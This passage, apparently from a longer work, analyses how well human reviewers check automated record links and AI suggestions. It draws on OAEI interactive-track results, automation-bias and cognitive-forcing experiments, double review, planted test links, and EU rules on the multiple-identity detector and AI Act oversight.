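The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI), which regularly compares matching programs, tests how well they cope with wrong answers. In its interactive track, a program can ask a simulated reviewer whether a candidate link is correct. The reviewer checks the link against an answer key but gives the wrong answer 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the time, depending on the rate the organisers choose. Repeating a question produces the same answer, so a program can't correct mistakes by asking again. Since 2016, a program has been able to combine up to three competing links in one question.

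Li and colleagues report results from 2015 to 2018. In the anatomy task, programs match 2,744 mouse anatomy terms with 3,304 human ones. The table gives each program's F1 in percent and the number of links it presented to a reviewer who made no mistakes.

| Program | Links asked about | No reviewer | 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML (2018) | 240 | 94.1 | 95.6 | 94.8 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
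| LogMap (2018) | 1,164 | 87.7 | 90.9 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 87.2 |
| XMap (2018) | 35 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| ALIN (2018) | 1,448 | 75.6 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 |
| ServOMBI (2015) | 1,128 | 75.2 | 76.3 | 71.1 | 65.9 | 59.7 |
| JarvisOM (2015) | 7 | 16.9 | 75.5 | 68.4 | 60.1 | 49.3 |

(The published table repeats ServOMBI's 20% figure in the 10% column. The 71.1 here follows from its precision and recall.)

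Every program did better with a perfect reviewer than with none, though XMap, which asked very few questions, barely changed. AML was already good without help, so a reviewer who was wrong 20% of the time made it slightly worse. ServOMBI asked about every link it had found, and most were correct, so the reviewer's mistakes mainly removed true links. An error rate of 10% was enough to make the review harmful.

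With only seven answers, JarvisOM gained far more than the others. It trains several classifiers, asks about pairs on which they disagree, and retrains them on the answers. The classifiers then determine all the links, so one wrong answer can shift the rule that the program applies to thousands of pairs.

We can estimate how many errors each wrong answer caused from the published averages. The next table compares the final lists at a 30% error rate with those from a perfect reviewer, counting both false links added and true links lost.

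| Program | Wrong answers received | Additional errors in the final list | Errors per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML (2018) | 88 | 84 | about 1 |
| ALIN (2018) | 405 | 414 | about 1 |
| LogMap (2018) | 349 | 109 | about 0.3 |
| JarvisOM (2015) | 1.7 | about 800 | several hundred |

JarvisOM's figures are rough because they average only three runs, but the difference is very large. Even with 30% of the answers wrong, it did much better than without a reviewer, so learning from a few answers was worthwhile for a program that started so badly. The effect also depended on how far it had to generalise from each answer. The answers it received covered about 0.5% of the links in the anatomy task and about half in smaller tasks on organising conferences, and Li and colleagues found no sign that its errors multiplied in the smaller tasks.

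The organisers use a different test for whether errors multiply. They score each program a second time against an answer key that includes the simulated reviewer's mistakes. If each wrong answer affects only one link, this second score should stay level as the error rate rises. They call that result *linear*. If the score falls, they conclude that the program has drawn further wrong inferences, and they call the result *supralinear*. OAEI (2022) classed ALIN as linear and LogMap as supralinear.

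However, the second score also falls when a program doesn't adopt a wrong answer, because its list then differs from the altered key. This seems to have happened with LogMap, whose final list gained only about one error for every three wrong answers. According to the 2022 results page, LogMap asks whether one term is broader than, narrower than or equal to the other, so a wrong answer may not always change the link it stores. The label "supralinear" is therefore weak evidence that LogMap spreads mistakes, though the evidence that JarvisOM does so is much stronger.

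The most recent results come from Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*. Only ALIN and LogMap took part in the interactive track:

| Task and program | No reviewer | 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy, ALIN | 91.3 | 93.2 | 90.9 | 88.7 | 86.5 |
| Anatomy, LogMap | 88.0 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 88.1 | 87.3 |
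| Conference, ALIN | 66.5 | 79.0 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 57.4 |
| Conference, LogMap | 68.6 | 72.3 | 70.0 | 68.3 | 68.0 |

ALIN lost almost 22 points in the conference tasks, although the organisers again found its errors mostly linear. It submitted 554 links for review, most of them false. When most candidates are false, even a fairly reliable reviewer wrongly confirms many of them. At a 10% error rate, only 56% of the yeses ALIN received were correct. A program can therefore lose many points without any mistake causing others, if it submits many links and accepts the reviewer's answers.

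The simulated reviewer is equally likely to be wrong about an easy link and a hard one, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Real reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult pairs, as the students who vetted links between requirements and tests did. A program like JarvisOM selects pairs for review because its classifiers give conflicting answers on them. If people find those pairs hard too, a reviewer who is wrong about 10% of all links could be wrong about far more than 10% of those used to train the matcher.

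## Ways to make the check a real one

An organisation has good reason to check more carefully when one wrong confirmation can fill in a dozen other records. Researchers have tried hiding the system's answer at first, warning people who hesitate, adding reviewers and planting errors, though mostly on tasks other than confirming links. Some laws also require a person to confirm what a system proposes, whether or not anyone has shown that people can do this well.

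### Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first

People who read "same person" before comparing two faces needed less resemblance to agree that they matched. A screen can avoid this by showing the clerk both Keller files and recording her answer before it shows the score. This step is a *cognitive forcing function*, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. Doctors use diagnostic checklists for the same purpose.

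*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing functions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar taste. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave figures for the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. In a quarter of the questions, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates.

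Some participants worked without the AI, and some saw its suggestion at once. The forcing designs made people answer first and then let them change their answer, or made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or showed it only if they clicked a button. These are the results for picking out the right ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
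| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people without an AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%, a difference Buçinca and colleagues didn't test. People may therefore have turned down more good suggestions along with the bad ones.

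The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports forcing in general more than it supports asking for an answer first. But a 30-second wait would add more than eight hours to a queue of 1,000 links, while asking for an answer first mainly adds a click, plus a second look when the system disagrees.

People found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, though those differences weren't significant. But when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that lets its clerks choose the screen they like most may therefore end up with the one on which they catch the fewest errors.

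The benefit also varied between people. Among those who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. For links, those cases might be the pairs in the middle of the review band, or the ones that would join two large groups.

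If the queue holds only pairs that the system flagged as possible matches, a reviewer knows part of the system's output even when the score is hidden. Qi and colleagues avoided this in their audit of company names by mixing pairs that the software had grouped together with pairs that it had kept apart. The reviewer first saw only the names, the country and random identifiers. With this method, someone has to read pairs that nobody proposed to link. The audit also had no second reviewer who saw the software's answers, so it can't show how much the precaution helped.

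Having people answer before they see the system's suggestion doesn't fully protect them from its influence either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed material on their own, then assessed it again with AI advice. The second time, they gave the AI's advice almost as much weight as their own earlier judgement, whether the advice would improve that judgement or make it worse. The advice influenced them more when they were under time pressure.

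People seem less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they are confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports this pattern in 206 cases where the first answers of 27 people differed from the AI's. This analysis came after the experiment, and people who felt unsure may have been right to switch. Still, if a linkage system saves the clerk's answers from before and after she reads the score, the hospital can send the pairs on which she changed her mind to someone else.

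The questions people are asked may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, with one planted error in each of three tasks. One group had to identify the assumptions behind a step of the plan, another had to say what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no extra questions.

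People who looked for assumptions overlooked significantly fewer errors than people who answered the "what if" question. Neither group differed significantly from people who had no extra questions, so the result doesn't show that either question is better than none. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no question (p = 0.002). The paper's conclusion that this question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than its evidence.

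For a link, the equivalent question might be "What would have to be true for these to be two people?" It would prompt the clerk to think of twins, but these experiments did not test it on pairs of records.

### Slowing people down or hurrying them up

Research on tracing has pointed against the assumption behind cognitive forcing that people make mistakes because they decide too fast. In one study's activity logs, students' decisions tended to be wrong when they had deliberated for a long time, and also when they had gone back to a link and reversed an earlier decision. The study had too few participants to establish either pattern statistically.

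Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar, in *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?* (2018), tried to discourage both habits by adding pop-up warnings to the tracing tool RETRO. The warnings appeared when hesitating or reversing a decision could lead to an error, and users could dismiss them. Fourteen students finished the task, all starting from the same list of candidate links. The task used the same Java formatting program as the experiment with 84 students.

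| Average result | Warnings (9 students) | No warnings (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 15.6% | 8.3% |
| Recall | 96% | 77.6% |
| F2 | 32.9% | 26.2% |
| Change in number of true links | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Time | 82 minutes | 75 minutes |

Chitre and colleagues call the study preliminary and report no significance test. The two groups started out equal in size, but more students in the group without warnings failed to finish, so the five who remained in it may not have been typical.

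The averages also raise doubts. If all nine warned students had reached the average precision and recall, their F2 would have been about 47%, not 33%. The gap suggests that one student had far higher precision than the others, and that most ended near or below 10%, much like the controls. Everyone also began with the same list, so the group that gained more true links should have ended with higher recall, but the table shows the reverse. Either "change" means something other than the net gain, or one of the figures is wrong.

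Even if the warnings helped, it isn't clear how, because Chitre and colleagues didn't measure how often the warnings appeared or what students did next. The warned students took longer, so a message meant to discourage hesitation may have worked by making them stop and think, as a forcing function does.

Hard links could explain why slow decisions were so often wrong. In this invented example, a reviewer has decided 200 links:

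| | Quick decisions | Wrong | Slow decisions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy links | 90 | 9 (10%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Hard links | 10 | 6 (60%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| All links | 100 | 15 (15%) | 100 | 33 (33%) |

She makes fewer errors when she takes longer, on both easy and hard links. Her slow decisions are wrong more than twice as often as her quick ones only because most of them concern hard links. If the extra time is what helps, hurrying her would make her worse.

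Lam and colleagues expect an ambiguous record, one with several plausible partners, to take much longer to settle than a record with one clear partner, and probably to attract more errors. The tracing logs recorded how long each decision took relative to the analyst's usual pace. This adjusts for people who read slowly, but not for links that would slow anyone down.

Difficulty can explain only some of the errors after reversals. Suppose a reviewer judges the same link twice, each time with the same chance q of being right, and the first judgement doesn't affect the second. She is as likely to change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, with probability q(1 − q) each way, so half of her reversals would be wrong however hard the links were. If clearly more than half of real reversals turned out to be wrong, reconsidering or something else, such as fatigue, would be making later judgements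 worse.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing quick and slow decisions on the same link, since every student in such a study sees the same pairs. Chitre and colleagues had collected more than 80 new logs that would allow this comparison. A stronger test would randomly give people more or less time for each link. Until someone shows that hesitation itself causes errors, it makes more sense to offer a clerk who pauses for a long time more evidence or a second opinion than to hurry her.

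A clerk who sees frequent pop-up warnings may also start closing them without reading them. *Who Does What?* (2026), an analysis of the roles that people give to language models in decisions, points to doctors' "alert fatigue" and to work in which forcing functions made overreliance worse.

### Two reviewers and a third

A second reviewer can catch mistakes without changing how the first one works. The South African study used two independent reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements. If each person is wrong with probability e and their mistakes are independent, this arrangement is wrong with probability

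3e² − 2e³

Take the reviewer who wrongly accepts 20% of false links and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. Three people like her would accept 10.4% of the false links and reject 0.7% of the true ones. This table gives the errors per 1,000 links, with both kinds counted equally:

| Correct links in the list | Accept all unread | One reviewer | Two and a third | Links the third must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
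| 50% | 500 | 125 | 56 | 208 |
| 90% | 100 | 65 | 17 | 118 |
| 98% | 20 | 53 | 9 | 100 |

The gain is most striking on the best list, because two people seldom reject the same true link by accident. The break-even precision rises from 94.1% to 99.2%, but the organisation pays for at least 2,100 readings instead of 1,000.

In practice, reviewers' mistakes aren't independent. Many of the students who vetted traceability links confirmed the same false ones. If one false link in ten looks right to everybody, adding reviewers can't bring the share of false links accepted below 10%. Showing the second reviewer different evidence could help more than showing her the same screen. For the Keller files, one clerk might compare the records while another telephones the clinic.

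In a study by Kabudula and colleagues, two reviewers each spent about five hours on 1,131 pairs, or roughly 16 seconds per pair. Precision rose slightly, but the study didn't test review by one person, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the second reviewer.

Another arrangement is to send the second reviewer only the difficult cases. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a set of Chinese recruitment data for testing AI systems, did this to check reference labels. One expert reviewed every item, a second took those that needed more review, and a third settled disagreements. This saves a lot of reading, but it relies on the first reviewer knowing when she is unsure. If she confidently merges the files of twins, the second reviewer never sees them. The project also had people independently label 760 records twice as a quality check. An organisation could do the same with a random sample of links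 that its clerks found easy.

### Planting links with known answers

An organisation usually can't tell how many false links a reviewer accepts, because it doesn't know which ones are false. It can find out by adding pairs with known answers to the reviewer's queue, such as the records of siblings whom a hospital has already told apart. If the reviewer confirms four of 20 planted false links, she has caught the other 16, or 80%.

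Twenty pairs give only a rough figure. If she catches 16 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. The hospital also has to plant true links, or she could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. It can then put both rates into the break-even condition to see whether her review is making the list better or worse.

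Planted errors can show how well people check a system's suggestions. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed were an AI's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A hospital that measured their accuracy only with correct suggestions would have badly overestimated how well they could check the system.

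The experiment measured how readers responded to wrong suggestions, not whether people become more careful when they know their queue contains planted errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends training doctors with deliberately wrong AI advice but doesn't test it. The case for planting errors among links rests on analogies like these.

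If the hospital makes false links by pairing records at random, the clerk will catch nearly all of them and seem better at checking than she is. Planting many false links may also make her more watchful than usual, because errors become more common in her queue. On a list of 1,000 links with 20 real errors, planting 20 more doubles the number. The software also has to keep planted links out of the live database, where a wrong confirmation could merge two real patients' files and the error could then spread.

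Known answers also let an organisation reward accuracy instead of speed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to an AI almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer, although the AI was usually wrong. When paid for accuracy, they asked the AI for advice less often, withheld judgement somewhat more and answered more accurately. The payments only partly corrected the problem, but the result suggests that people who press "same person" when they should press "unsure" may be able to do better if they have a reason to.

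### Shorter queues

Limiting how many links the clerk checks each day gives her more time for each one and could spare her the long sessions in which people get worse at spotting mismatched faces. Time pressure also moved the pathologists' judgments closer to the AI's, which is another reason for a limit. None of these experiments tested a daily limit, so they don't show what it should be.

A longer review queue may add little. In the South African study, Kabudula and colleagues widened the review to 3,492 pairs. Each of the two reviewers then needed about 15 hours instead of five, but precision improved only slightly over the shorter review. The extra pairs had scores further from the threshold, where the program was already more likely to be right.

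Someone still has to decide which links to leave out. A hospital that wants to estimate how many of its links are correct needs to check only a sample, and Lam and colleagues propose a method for choosing it. They group the pairs by score, by which fields agree and by how many plausible matches each record has. They then set how precise the estimate should be for each group, with stricter limits for high scores and ambiguous records. If that means checking too many pairs, they loosen all the limits by the same factor until the work fits the budget.

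In a simulation with 478,307 candidate pairs, the full plan required review of 22.9% of them and the reduced plan 7.2%. With the reduced plan, the average error in the estimated share of true matches rose from 4.2 to 9.3 percentage points. In one of the middle groups, where 27% of the pairs were true matches, the error rose from 11.4 to 23.3 points. It stayed below 1.2 points in the three highest-scoring groups.

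At 16 seconds per pair, the full plan would take one person nearly 490 hours and the shorter one about 150. Those figures are probably too low, because the method deliberately picks ambiguous records. The simulation assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, so it didn't test whether people would judge the shorter list more accurately. A short queue protects patients only if the system leaves the unread pairs undecided instead of merging them without review.

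### Coloured links at the EU's borders

For some links, the law decides who has to check them. The EU keeps separate databases on visa applicants, border crossings, wanted people and others. Its Regulation 2019/817 provides for a *multiple-identity detector*, which looks for people who appear in these databases under more than one identity. When an authority creates or updates a file, the system compares fingerprints, face images, names and travel documents with the files in other databases, and it gives each link it creates a colour:

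| Colour | What the link means |
|---|---|
| White | The files belong to one person, and any difference between them is legitimate |
| Yellow | The data conflict, and nobody has checked why |
| Green | The files belong to different people who happen to share some details |
| Red | One person is using several identities without justification, or different people are wrongly using the same one |

A yellow link is a candidate link that the law requires an official to review. Suppose a woman applies for a visa, marries, and crosses the border under her new surname. Her fingerprints match but her surname has changed, so the link may be yellow. After seeing her marriage certificate, the official changes it to white. If two travellers share a name and birth date but have different fingerprints, an official can change the link between them to green.

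The system can create some white links automatically when the data agree well enough, but an official must decide on green and red ones. That official usually works for the authority whose new or changed file produced the link, such as the border guards or the visa office. The official must assess each link separately, so they can't accept a whole group with one click.

At the border, the regulation requires the official to start the check in the traveller's presence, let her explain the circumstances, and carry it out within 12 hours where possible. Her explanation gives the official evidence that isn't in the databases. The regulation also prevents a red link from having legal consequences by itself, so the authority has to rely on the underlying data, which matters if the official chose the wrong colour for the link.

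The detector was not yet in use in October 2025, when the EU began operating the Entry/Exit System, its database of border crossings. The detector can start only after testing and a separate decision by the European Commission. Before then, a central unit has to check the people already in the databases for multiple identities. Its staff could therefore face their longest queue at the start, when they have the least experience with the links.

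### What the AI Act asks of the person who checks

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of systems. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. They must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough to prevent it, since the labels in Fysh and Bindemann's face experiment influenced even people told to ignore them. A company that wants effective oversight therefore has to consider when the screen shows the verdict, as well as what the training covers.

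For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm an identification before an organisation acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second officer who has read the first one's answer may simply agree with it.

EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong identification can do great harm. The rule also doesn't apply when a system only checks that a person is who she claims to be, as when a gate compares a traveller's face with her passport. It doesn't apply when software compares names and birth dates either, as in the Keller case.

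These duties were due to apply to such systems from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

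### When a duty to confirm gives false comfort

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. For example, the EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Washington State allows some uses of face recognition if high-impact decisions are subject to "meaningful human review".

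Green's first objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. Legislators seldom cite evidence that people can, and the guidance that does discuss evidence usually warns that people rely too much on the algorithm. This leads to his second objection, that if a human check makes a flawed system look acceptable, an agency can adopt the system without fixing the flaw and then blame the employee who approved the result when something goes wrong.

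The same could happen with patient files. A hospital might buy a matcher with poor precision because a clerk confirms every merge. Many of the merges she confirmed could still be wrong, but the hospital's records would show that a person had approved each one.

Defenders of these rules can reply that people don't always fail. The law students who reviewed debt cases caught most of their assistant's mistakes when they had training, a fixed list of requirements and the original documents. Many of the policies in Green's survey also concern predictions that a judge can't check when making the decision, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime if released. But a clerk may be able to find out whether two files describe the same woman by making a telephone call. Removing the clerk would remove the only person who could stop a wrong merge before it takes effect.

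This reply is more convincing for a well-designed check than for a mere requirement to have one. It gives a reason to expect that people can verify some links, but not that a particular clerk with 400 pairs waiting will do so. Article 14 requires a design that makes oversight effective, not just a human decision, but it doesn't specify what share of errors the person has to catch.

Green would let governments keep human review and use some algorithms, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could start. This process would take time and money, and it would be excessive for a program that merges duplicate mailing addresses. A hospital could apply the first stage to patient files by planting links known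 to be true or false in a trial queue, then publishing how many false links its clerks accepted and how many true ones they rejected.
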